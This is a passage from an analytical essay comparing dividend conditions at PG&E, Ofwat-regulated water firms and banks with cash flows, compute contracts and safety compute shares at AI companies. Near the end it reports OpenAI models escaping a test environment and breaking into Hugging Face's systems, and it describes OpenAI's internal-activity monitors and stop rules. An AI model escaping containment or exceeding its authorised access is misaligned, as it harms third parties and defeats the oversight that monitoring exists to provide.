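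Public promises to shareholders were another sign available early. BP in 2004 and Boeing in 2016 each promised shareholders all their spare cash. Catchpole reports that Muilenburg also pledged in 2016 to roughly double Boeing's profit margins, which would have added pressure to cut costs. Such promises might be a better sign than the payout share because they appear before the money goes out. But they stand out here only because both companies later had disasters. Before relying on them, someone would need to find all the companies that made similar promises and count how many stayed safe.

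## Courts and regulators that made dividends conditional

Judges and regulators can demand records that investors never see, so they don't have to guess from a company's payouts how much safety work it has put off. Some have also made dividends depend on whether a company meets its obligations. A federal judge did this to PG&E in 2019. The water regulator for England and Wales has written a similar condition into company licences, and bank regulators agreed on their own version in 2010.

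### PG&E's probation order

At a hearing on 2 April 2019, Judge Alsup added five conditions to PG&E's probation for the San Bruno crimes. He repeated them word for word a year later in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Modifying Conditions of Probation* (2020). PG&E had to:

- comply fully with all laws on clearing vegetation around power lines
- meet the targets in its own wildfire plan, which included clearing some 375,000 trees that year, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Tells PG&E to Hold Dividends* (2019)
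- accept unannounced inspections by the court's monitor
- keep accurate, verifiable records of its tree work and report to the monitor every month
- provide enough money and staff for all of this, and train its own crews if it couldn't find contractors.

As part of the fifth condition, Alsup ordered that "PG&E may not issue any dividends until it is in compliance with" all the vegetation requirements, so that the company would have the money to meet them.

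PG&E had replied to a draft of these terms in its *Response to Second Order to Show Cause* (2019). It said it had already stopped paying dividends and would pay none while it was bankrupt, so it didn't ask Alsup to drop the ban but reserved the right to object later. It expected the ban to cause trouble after the bankruptcy, when it would need to sell shares to pay for improvements. Some institutions can't or won't buy shares that pay no dividend, and PG&E couldn't borrow the full amount instead because the CPUC requires it to balance debt with shareholders' money.

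The company objected more strongly to the duty itself, saying it could keep every tree near its lines compliant at every moment only by clear-cutting on an impossible scale. If that was true, a strict reading of the order would have banned dividends for as long as the order lasted. PG&E asked Alsup to count only violations that state regulators had already found, but he kept his original wording.

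It isn't clear whether he ever answered the point about raising money. Courthouse News reported that he dismissed it at the hearing as "a problem of your own making". But in KQED's longer quotation of the exchange, he was replying to PG&E's lawyer, who had said that the company didn't have eyes on every tree.

A year later PG&E was still far from compliance. In his 2020 order, Alsup wrote that 22,000 trees PG&E had identified as hazardous still needed work. Regulators had sent the company more than 40 notices of clearance violations in 2019, and it had finished only 80% of a programme of extra inspections in areas of high fire risk. PG&E now had more than 1,000 inspectors and about 5,000 tree workers under contract, but Alsup estimated that the company would need close to a decade to comply even if they worked perfectly.

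The judge didn't have a decade, because the probation was due to end in January 2022 and he couldn't extend it. PG&E declared its next dividend on common shares almost two years after that date, so the ban probably never stopped a payment the company would otherwise have made. The order is therefore a poor test of whether stopping dividends gets trees cut.

The order's other terms seem to have mattered more. The monitor checked lines that PG&E's contractors had just inspected and found 3,280 risky trees they had missed. In ten cases, PG&E's records wrongly showed that crews had dealt with a tree. Without the monitor's field checks, a court relying on those records could have lifted the ban too early. In response, Alsup ordered PG&E in 2020 to employ its own inspectors to check the contractors' work.

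The biggest safety gain of 2019 came from switching off dangerous lines during windstorms, which he had urged but not required. No one died and no homes burned that season in fires started by PG&E's distribution lines, the lower lines that trees can reach. After the shutoffs, crews found 365 fallen trees and limbs on the lines, and PG&E thought 291 of them would probably have caused sparks. The shutoffs were hard on customers, but PG&E could do them without first clearing the backlog.

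### Ofwat's dividend condition

Ofwat regulates the regional water monopolies of England and Wales, whose licences already barred dividends that would impair a company's ability to finance its work. Ofwat's *Decision under sections 13 and 12A of the Water Industry Act 1991* (2023) added that, from 17 May 2023, companies could pay dividends only under a policy that takes account of their investment needs, their long-term financial strength and "service delivery for customers and the environment over time". Several companies opposed the change. Ofwat did not need their consent because a 2021 law had given it the power to change licences without it, according to the UK government's *Government supports new Ofwat powers to tackle water company dividends*.

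Ofwat based its case partly on its experience as a regulator. Financial pressure had recently led one company, which Ofwat didn't name, to try to postpone important spending that customers had already funded. Ofwat learned of this attempt in time to object, whereas Overland had to reconstruct PG&E's underspending on gas pipelines years afterwards. Ofwat had also found that nine of the 17 companies whose prices it controls fell short of its expectations on dividends.

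The condition contains no formula. Ofwat said it would judge performance "in the round and over time" and didn't expect a company to hit every target before paying a dividend. Under Alsup's order, a single overgrown tree could in theory block a dividend, and Ofwat's approach avoids that problem. But it also gives a board more room to argue that it considered performance and decided to pay anyway.

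Thames Water, which serves about a quarter of the British population, made roughly that argument in the first case Ofwat brought. The company had paid its holding company £37.5 million in October 2023 and £158.3 million in March 2024. Ofwat (2024) accepted £27.1 million of the second payment, which was for pension contributions. It objected to the other £131.3 million, which involved Thames giving up tax losses to other group companies. Thames could have used those losses to reduce its future tax bills, so Ofwat considered this a transfer of value out of the regulated business.

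Ofwat confirmed an £18.2 million penalty against Thames Water on 28 May 2025. It found that the company had not properly considered its past performance, and that the board's main focus "continued to be on its shareholders", as quoted in Peters & Peters' *Thames Water fined nearly £123 million for breach of licence conditions* (2025). The penalty is about 11% of the £168.8 million in dividends that broke the rule. Ofwat had started from 1% of the relevant turnover and reduced it to 0.75% because this was the first case, according to The Water Report's *Thames spared enforcement but is hit with £18m fine for dividend payments* (2024). Ofwat also arranged to deduct the surrendered tax losses from the tax allowances that customers will fund in future, so that customers don't pay for those losses.

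Thames Water replied that it had declared the dividends "following a consideration of the Company's legal and regulatory obligations". It had given a fuller answer when Ofwat first proposed the penalty, reported in ITV News' *Thames Water fined for 'unjustified' dividend payments to shareholders* (2024). It said that none of the money had gone to shareholders outside the group, who had received no dividend since 2017 and would get none until at least 2030. Thames had also told Ofwat that it needed to make the payments to keep its access to debt markets. Even if this is true, it doesn't answer Ofwat's complaint, because money or tax losses that help a parent company are no longer available to the business that runs the sewers.

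On the same day, Ofwat fined Thames £104.5 million over its sewage operations. About three-quarters of its storm overflows, which release untreated sewage when heavy rain fills the system, were spilling routinely, according to the BBC's *Thames Water fined £122.7m in biggest ever penalty*. Ofwat had therefore found both that Thames neglected its duty and that its dividends were improper, but this doesn't mean the dividends caused the spills. They came late in the company's decline, and most of their value was in tax losses, which Thames couldn't have spent on sewers straight away. Critics have long blamed much larger dividends from earlier years, but the new condition doesn't cover those years.

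The penalty also goes to the Treasury, taking money from a company that needs to repair its network. Ofwat let Thames pay 20% of both fines by the end of September 2025, and Thames did so, as a minister confirmed in *Letter from Lord Katz to Baroness Blower* (Katz, 2025). The rest is due 30 days after a financial rescue improves the company's cash position or after it leaves special administration, a form of insolvency for essential services, and by March 2030 at the latest (Ofwat, 2025). At the start of December 2026, Thames's board was recommending a rescue by its creditors, but Ofwat had not yet decided on it, according to *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat* (Wraight, 2026).

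Ofwat also has a blunter rule called cash lock-up. If a company's credit rating falls too low, it can't pay dividends or make most other transfers to its group without Ofwat's approval. Thames entered lock-up in April 2024 after a downgrade, a month after the second of the two dividends. Ofwat tightened the rule in April 2025. It now applies one step higher on the rating scale, after a three-month grace period in which companies can argue that their finances are sound.

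### Banks, and what makes a rule enforceable

Banks face a rule that is simpler to apply. Under standards agreed by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and regulators, a bank needs high-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, equal to at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. It should hold another 2.5% as a buffer against losses. A bank below the combined 7% can keep operating but must limit dividends, buybacks and discretionary bonuses. Just below 7% it has to retain at least 40% of its earnings, and this rises in steps to 100% near the minimum. A bank at 6%, for example, could pay out no more than 40% of its earnings. Supervisors can enforce this fairly easily because banks already calculate the ratio in a standard way, although some use their own models to estimate risk. Retaining earnings also directly restores a bank's capital, whereas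 PG&E would still have to spend the money it retained on safety work such as cutting trees.

| Rule | What the authority measures | How it checks | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E's probation | Compliance with tree-clearing laws | Monitor inspects lines and records | Ban all dividends |
| Ofwat's dividend condition | Service, environmental performance and investment needs | Reviews company data and the board's reasons | Penalise the company afterwards |
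| Ofwat's cash lock-up | Credit rating | Uses agencies' ratings | Block payments in advance |
| Bank capital buffer | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Supervisors examine the bank's figures | Limit payouts in steps |

To work, a rule of this kind needs a measurable duty, access to reliable records, and the power to stop a payment before it leaves the company. Alsup could stop payments, and the monitor gave him much of the access he needed, but he set a standard that PG&E could not meet before his authority ran out. Ofwat's dividend condition was weakest at stopping payments, because Ofwat acted on the Thames dividends only after the company had paid them. Ofwat's records may also need improvement. In *Reforming the water sector* (2026), the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee called for better verification of the data that water companies supply. It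 also preferred faster turnaround regimes to ever larger fines.

A credit rating is easy to measure, but it mainly reflects whether a company can repay its lenders, not how safely it operates. A water company could protect its rating for a while by postponing repairs, and so stay out of lock-up while its pipes got worse. The bank rule measures capital, which is what it is meant to preserve. A comparable rule for a refinery would have to measure something like overdue inspections, counted by someone independent.

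Under these rules, the authority restricts a payout only after finding an unmet duty or a weak financial position. It does not treat a high payout as evidence of neglect, and a company that meets its obligations can pay its shareholders as much as before.

### Do conditions on dividends drive investors away?

Companies argue that such rules make raising money more expensive, which could leave them with less to invest in safety. Seven water companies, including Thames, commissioned the accounting firm KPMG to make this case to Ofwat. KPMG argued that investors buy utility shares for their steady dividends and would demand a higher return if a regulator could interrupt the payments. It also used a version of Jensen's argument that payouts stop managers from wasting cash.

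If the rule raised the return investors demand on £5 billion of shareholders' money by 0.2 percentage points, it would cost £10 million a year. That would be worth paying if it prevented even one company from skipping a much larger amount of essential maintenance, but not if companies were already doing the work. Ofwat expected no material effect on the cost of capital it allows for in customers' bills. It thought cheaper borrowing might offset any rise in the return shareholders require, since lenders benefit when cash stays in the company.

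As evidence, Ofwat noted that listed water companies' market values, relative to their assets, had stayed at or above their long-term average since it first suggested the changes in December 2021. This is more reassuring about strong companies than weak ones. Two of the listed groups, Severn Trent and United Utilities, supported the dividend condition, so they presumably didn't expect it to cost them much. Thames isn't listed, so share prices can't show what investors would have charged it.

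Ofwat had a better answer to the worry that managers will waste the cash a company keeps, because a company with a long list of necessary repairs has an obvious use for it. Jensen's oil companies wasted money because they had too few good projects, and a water company whose sewers overflow doesn't have that problem. Managers can still spend the money badly, as the poor inspections by PG&E's contractors showed, but paying it to shareholders wouldn't have improved those inspections.

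PG&E's objection is harder to dismiss because it was about a company that needs new shareholders to pay for repairs. If they can't receive dividends until the company clears a backlog left by earlier managers, they may not invest, and the backlog will last longer. The CPUC had accepted some of this reasoning after San Bruno. According to PG&E, it set the 2015 penalty at a level that would not impair the company's ability to keep paying dividends.

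Thames is a partial test of whether such rules scare off new money. Its creditors proposed to put in £3.5 billion of equity and write off £6.4 billion of debt, according to Reuters' *Thames Water's creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026), even though the company is subject to both of Ofwat's rules. But they had already lent Thames billions, so they had reasons to invest that a newcomer wouldn't. A regulator could reduce the risk of scaring off new money by copying the bank rule and allowing larger dividends as the backlog shrinks. Under Alsup's order, by contrast, PG&E still couldn't have paid a dividend after clearing 90% of its dangerous trees.

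## Where the cash goes at AI companies that pay no dividends

A condition on dividends has no effect on a company that doesn't pay any, and a warning sign based on payouts is just as useless. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is the best-documented example. Before listing its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026, it had to publish a prospectus, which describes a company's business and finances in detail for investors. The prospectus confirmed that Anthropic won't pay dividends soon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) covers the subject under the heading "There Will Be No Dividends".

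### Anthropic's cash

Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025, according to the research firm Sacra. Investors supplied far more, including $65 billion in a single funding round in May (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Mowshowitz puts the total it had ever raised at $141 billion, so it had nearly all of that money left.

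Unless Anthropic bought a lot of shares from its staff, its payout share for those months was close to zero, and its net payouts were negative by tens of billions of dollars. An outsider can't learn anything about safety from either figure, because a careless AI company that was raising money and paying nothing to shareholders would report the same thing.

The cash identity also doesn't show these companies' largest expense, compute, which is the computing power used to develop and run their models. Anthropic rents most of its compute, so that cost is already deducted from operating cash flow, whereas Boeing paid its shareholders out of operating cash flow. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $18.8 billion over the nine months. Adding that back to operating cash flow gives about $25.4 billion, of which compute took roughly 74%. This percentage is only a rough guide, because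 companies don't always pay an expense in the period they record it.

A company that owned its data centres would record much of the same cost as investment and report a higher operating cash flow. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, so its figures may shift for this reason alone.

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You found that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue has grown faster, and compute spending fell from about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of it a year later, according to Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

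Some of this money goes to shareholders as payment for compute rather than as payouts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and also sell it compute, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Buying compute from a shareholder at a fair price is an ordinary purchase, but overpaying would amount to a hidden dividend, a little like the tax losses that Thames Water gave up to other companies in its group. There is no sign that Anthropic overpays, but outsiders can't easily check because it blacked out the prices of its chips in the contracts it published, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

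### Who got the money from the listing

Anthropic's initial public offering was the largest on record. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). The company sold 956.4 million of those shares, raising $79.4 billion before fees. Existing holders sold the other 23.6 million, worth about $2.0 billion.

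Only the $79.4 billion counts as new shares in the cash identity. The $2.0 billion went directly from new investors to old ones, so Anthropic neither received nor paid any of it. It made up 2.4% of the total, so almost all of the sale raised money for the company rather than cashing out early investors.

The split became more lopsided in the last two days. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described an offer of 825 million shares at $70 to $78. The final offer added 155 million shares, all sold by the company. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and had fallen to around $95 by the afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

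### How large are the compute commitments?

Published totals for Anthropic's spending commitments range from $417 billion to $900.9 billion, because the company kept signing deals during the autumn and reporters counted different things. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* appeared in September, before the prospectus. When the prospectus came out on 26 October, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported only the leases, while *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gave one figure for cloud computing and a much larger one that included leased chips. Anthropic published fuller totals in November, which *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) and *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) explain.

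| Date in 2026 | Total ($bn) | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 517 | Compute deals from the previous 11 months | The Information |
| 26 October | 417 | Future compute and infrastructure leases | Hoffman and colleagues |
| 26 October | At least 475 | Cloud computing purchases | Kahn |
| 26 October | Up to 750 | Cloud purchases plus leased chips | Kahn |
| 2 November | 895.4 | Purchases and leases of every kind | Cape Fear Advisors |
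| 10 November | 900.9 | The same, eight days later | EconoTimes |

Other readers of the October prospectus reached different totals. Forlini gave a total of up to $567 billion. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, quoted an investor who put the total at $637 billion, and Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion. The November figures are the best to use because they come from Anthropic's own totals and cover both purchases and leases.

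But $900.9 billion overstates what Anthropic must pay regardless of what happens. About $213.8 billion of the 2 November total was for deals that someone could still cancel, or that depended on a supplier first getting finance, buildings or permits. That leaves about $682 billion of firmer commitments. The payments are also spread out to 2045. Anthropic expected to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and about half of the total before the end of 2030.

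If Anthropic spends less than the agreed minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Sean puts those minimums at $121.3 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon. But either side can end Anthropic's deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after an initial period, even though payments could reach $3.1 billion a month.

### Four questions for a substitute

If payouts are no use as a warning sign at these companies, another kind of spending might work instead. Buybacks seemed informative because they use the company's own cash, managers are free to decide against them, and outsiders can see them. A good substitute should share these features and compete with safety work for money or other resources.

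If employees sell $5 billion of shares in a tender offer, the effect on their company's cash depends on who buys them. If the company does, it has carried out a buyback and has $5 billion less to spend. If outside investors do, the company's cash doesn't change. News stories often give the size of a tender offer without making clear who paid, so an outsider has to find that out before treating it as a payout. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that some Anthropic employees sold shares privately to investors before the listing, and sales like that don't take money from safety.

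Employee share sales could help safety, because employees who have already sold some of their shares have less to lose if they object to a risky release. But regular sales at rising prices also give staff a reason to care about the next price. Neither effect would appear in the company's cash flow.

**Revenue shares.** Partners often take a cut of an AI company's sales. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which charge a fee, as Fried explains. OpenAI has long owed Microsoft a share of its revenue. Managers can't skip these payments after signing the contract, but the payments shrink when sales fall, so they put less pressure on a struggling company than a fixed bill would.

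**Share-based pay.** Paying staff in shares uses little cash, though a company may spend some on the taxes its employees owe when they receive the shares. It may therefore leave more money for safety work than paying them entirely in cash. The concern, as in Lazonick's criticism of executive pay, is that people who own a lot of shares may resist anything that would hurt the price. At an AI company, these shareholders could include the researchers who run safety tests as well as the executives.

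Outsiders can find share-based pay in a listed company's accounts, but the profit figures companies emphasise sometimes exclude it. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter of 2026. Sacra notes that this excludes share-based pay and about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. With those costs included, the margin was minus 3%.

**Acquisitions.** Managers choose whether to buy another company, and large purchases are usually public. A purchase uses cash unless the buyer pays in shares. Jensen thought acquisitions were one of the main ways managers waste spare cash. But an AI company could also buy a firm that tests models or protects computer systems, so total spending on acquisitions doesn't show whether they helped or hurt safety.

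**Long compute contracts** are by far the largest of the candidates, and they could affect safety by creating a need for revenue. Anthropic acknowledged this need in the prospectus, where it wrote "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Kahn points out that many of its customers can cut their use or leave at short notice, while Anthropic must still pay its own bills.

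Fixed compute bills make it more expensive to delay a model for safety. Suppose a company delays a new model for three months of extra safety tests and loses $3 billion of revenue. If it pays only for the compute it uses, it might save $1.5 billion by serving fewer customers, so the delay costs it $1.5 billion. If it has to pay for the compute anyway, the delay costs the full $3 billion, but its safety researchers could use the idle computers at almost no extra cost.

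Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that too little capacity could send customers to competitors and too much could leave Anthropic without the revenue to pay for it, according to EconoTimes. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is lower than expected. If Anthropic has kept to this plan, the contracts should put less pressure on it than their size suggests.

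Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo's account of the contracts. The pressure resembles that of the earnings targets Almeida and colleagues studied, because narrowly missing one could be expensive. The published contracts black out the targets, so outsiders can't tell when Anthropic is close to missing one.

This is how the candidates do on the four questions:

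| Candidate | Uses the company's cash? | Optional? | Public? | Competes with safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tender offer, company buys | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company is listed | It could, like any buyback |
| Tender offer, investors buy | No | Yes | Sometimes | Not for cash |
| Revenue share | Yes | Not after signing | Partly | Little, since it falls with sales |
| Share-based pay | Mostly no | Largely | Yes, if the company is listed | Not for cash, but it can affect motives |
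| Acquisition | Yes, unless it pays in shares | Yes | Usually, if large | It could, for cash and staff |
| Long compute contract | Yes | Not after signing | Partly | Through the need for revenue |

Tender offers in which the company buys the shares come closest to passing because they are buybacks, so they would have the same weaknesses as a warning sign. An outsider can probably learn more from compute contracts, even though they fail the question about choice. Like the debt Jensen recommended, these contracts commit managers to payments they can't quietly reduce in a bad year.

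An outsider could track this pressure by dividing the payments due over the next year by current annualized revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate, and it had $70.7 billion of payments due. The ratio is about 1.04, so a year of revenue at that level wouldn't quite cover those payments, even before salaries. Too few AI companies have published the figures to tell yet whether a high ratio predicts neglect of safety.

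The ratio also depends on incomplete records. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the filings of companies that supply it, invest in it or host its computers. Only four of the 18 relationships were named by both parties. One of the others was a commitment of about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, which Akamai disclosed but Anthropic's prospectus didn't name.

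Anthropic can also put off paying rent in cash. Broadcom, a chip supplier, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, instead. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years. In the meantime, Anthropic's cash flow would look healthier than if it had paid the rent, so an outsider should look at new notes as well as cash.

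### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI isn't planning to list its shares until 2027, according to Ortutay, so it doesn't have to publish the same accounts, and outsiders have to rely on announcements and estimates. *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) put OpenAI's compute commitments at $750 billion in September. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put its revenue at that time at just over $40 billion a year. The commitments were almost 19 times annual revenue.

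Anthropic's ratio was about 8 on the figures available in September, when it had $517 billion of deals and reported revenue of $65 billion a year, and about 13 on the November figures. It rose partly because Anthropic signed more deals in between and partly because the prospectus revealed commitments that outsiders hadn't counted. OpenAI's ratio could change just as much when it publishes a prospectus, so these numbers don't show that OpenAI is under more pressure.

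SpaceX has published more, but what it has published is harder to interpret. The company owns xAI, which makes the Grok models, and raised about $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) says that in October SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, driven by its AI business.

That profit is a poor measure of how xAI's own models are doing, because SpaceX also rents out compute. One unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.0 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. SpaceX may therefore be earning much of its AI income from a competitor while its own models lose money. An outsider could know exactly how much cash the group made and where it went, and still not know whether xAI had postponed any safety work.

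### Alphabet and Meta

Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, both pay dividends. They are among the five technology companies whose combined buybacks fell to $13.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to 金融界.

An outsider who treated heavy payouts as a warning sign would have worried less about these companies in 2026, just as they were spending heavily on AI. The fall in buybacks shows that managers will give up payouts for something they want badly enough, but not that safety teams got any of the money.

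Alphabet has also been raising money. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. By comparison, all five companies together spent $50.6 billion on dividends and buybacks over the nine months. If Alphabet raises the full $80 billion within a year by selling new shares, its net payouts that year could well be negative, as PG&E's were.

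Readers can learn little about an AI unit from its parent company's group accounts. Alphabet's cash comes largely from advertising, and its data centres serve its search engine, its AI researchers and its cloud customers, which include Anthropic. A rise in Alphabet's spending on data centres might therefore help a competitor train its next model.

Safety spending is also small on this scale. If a group with $150 billion of operating cash flow paid out $15 billion, and then closed a safety team costing $200 million a year, its payout share would fall from 10% to 9.99%. Anyone who wanted to know about the team would have to ask about the AI unit itself, because a dividend set by the group's board would be almost irrelevant.

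### Does a full bank account protect safety?

The counter-argument to these worries is that the leading AI companies have more money than they can spend, at least for now. Cohn and Wardlaw found that workplaces became safer when their owners gained cash. If AI works similarly, a company that has just raised $79 billion should be less likely to cut safety work than one that is running out of money. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic closely, lists its low spending among his main conclusions from the prospectus.

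Ortutay is less confident, writing that Anthropic would probably use up its cash quickly without new money. A rough calculation suggests that the listing gave it a lot of time. Anthropic's adjusted costs, excluding compute, were running at about $18 billion a year. If revenue stayed at $67.8 billion a year, the company would be $21 billion short in the first year, when $70.7 billion of commitments are due. After that, its commitments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, which would leave it about $68 billion short each year.

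After the listing, Anthropic had about $211 billion, including its cash and investments at the end of September. On these assumptions, the money would last nearly four years. This estimate leaves out taxes, interest and a separate $26 billion placement that EconoTimes reported. Anthropic could also save money by ending the SpaceX deal, and it might be able to raise more. Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. So Anthropic could probably afford to delay a model for a few months, even if it lost billions of dollars in sales.

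Anthropic's ownership structure might help too. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its work. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and most of the shares held by business partners don't have votes. Investors who wanted quick profits or a dividend would therefore find it hard to get them, but they also couldn't easily force the founders to be more careful.

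But plenty of cash is not enough to protect safety. BP had it before Texas City and Boeing before the MAX crashes, and in both cases the pressure on safety came from targets, costs and competition. AI companies face all three. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own AI research, and Anthropic won't slow down its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does.

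Amodei said in September that the industry should slow down so safety measures can catch up, Ortutay reports. If his competitors refused, Anthropic could pay its bills from savings during a delay, but the savings wouldn't bring back customers who had moved to a better model. Boeing had a similar problem in 2011, when American Airlines wouldn't wait for an entirely new aircraft.

A company with $200 billion in savings can't plausibly say it lacked the money to hire safety researchers or pay outside testers. It could still say it lacked compute, since the same chips can be used to serve customers, train the next model or run safety experiments, and even a rich company may have to wait years for more.

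## The share of computing power given to safety

An AI company can put off safety work without changing any figure in its accounts. If it moves 1,000 rented chips from safety experiments to training its next model, it pays the same rent. The closest equivalent of postponed maintenance at such a company is therefore safety work delayed because the chips are being used for more capable models. One way to look for this delay is to check the safety share of compute, the part of a company's research compute that goes to safety work.

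### Anthropic's 6%

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, reports measurements of how much of the company's research AI does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

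From 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The share was about 12% if only research work that relied on AI models is counted.

Anthropic called these estimates conservative. They exclude work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute used to run its safety classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic also noted that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't directly measure how much effort the company puts into safety.

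A safety share measured over a single week can be misleading. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute a week, 6 of them for safety, and then finishes a training run that was using 40. Its safety share rises from 6% to 10% until the next run starts, although its safety work hasn't changed. The share can also fall while safety work grows. If total research compute doubles and safety compute rises by half, the share drops from 6% to 4.5%.

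A small share can also be a lot of money. By You's figures, Anthropic was spending roughly $750 million a week on compute that quarter. If half of that went to research, 6% of the research half would be more than $20 million a week. The July figure is useful mainly as a baseline for later ones, provided Anthropic keeps counting the same way. Anthropic calls the measurements a prototype and says comparisons between companies would need common methods and independent checks. It plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor figures like these.

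### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, though people often describe the pledge as a promise to the new team.

OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of its computing power, then disbanded the team less than a year later. Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never got close to 20%, as Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning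 that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the computing power coming in the final year. On the last reading, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise when it closed the team, though the closure made the promise hard to take seriously.

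The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose the company had 100 units of compute in the first year and reserved 20 of them for safety every year. If its total tripled annually, about the growth rate You found for OpenAI's compute spending, it would have 2,700 units by the fourth year. Reserving the same 20 units would still keep the promise, but they would be only 0.7% of the total.

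This is still the clearest known case of deferred safety spending at an AI company. OpenAI had identified the work and called it critical to its mission, then refused to provide the chips for it. Like PG&E's gas managers, the people responsible asked for specific resources and didn't get them. The evidence is weaker than in PG&E's case because it comes mostly from anonymous sources instead of internal papers, but it came out before any accident.

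### Pausing, monitoring and shelving

OpenAI later did several things that delayed its work or cost it money. These actions can be better evidence than a published percentage, because a company can relabel a research project without spending anything but can't recover two weeks of lost training time.

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also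 put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold without giving an end date.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was slowing its training and had shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes the slowdown as "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it covers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that OpenAI won't bill its customers for the monitoring.

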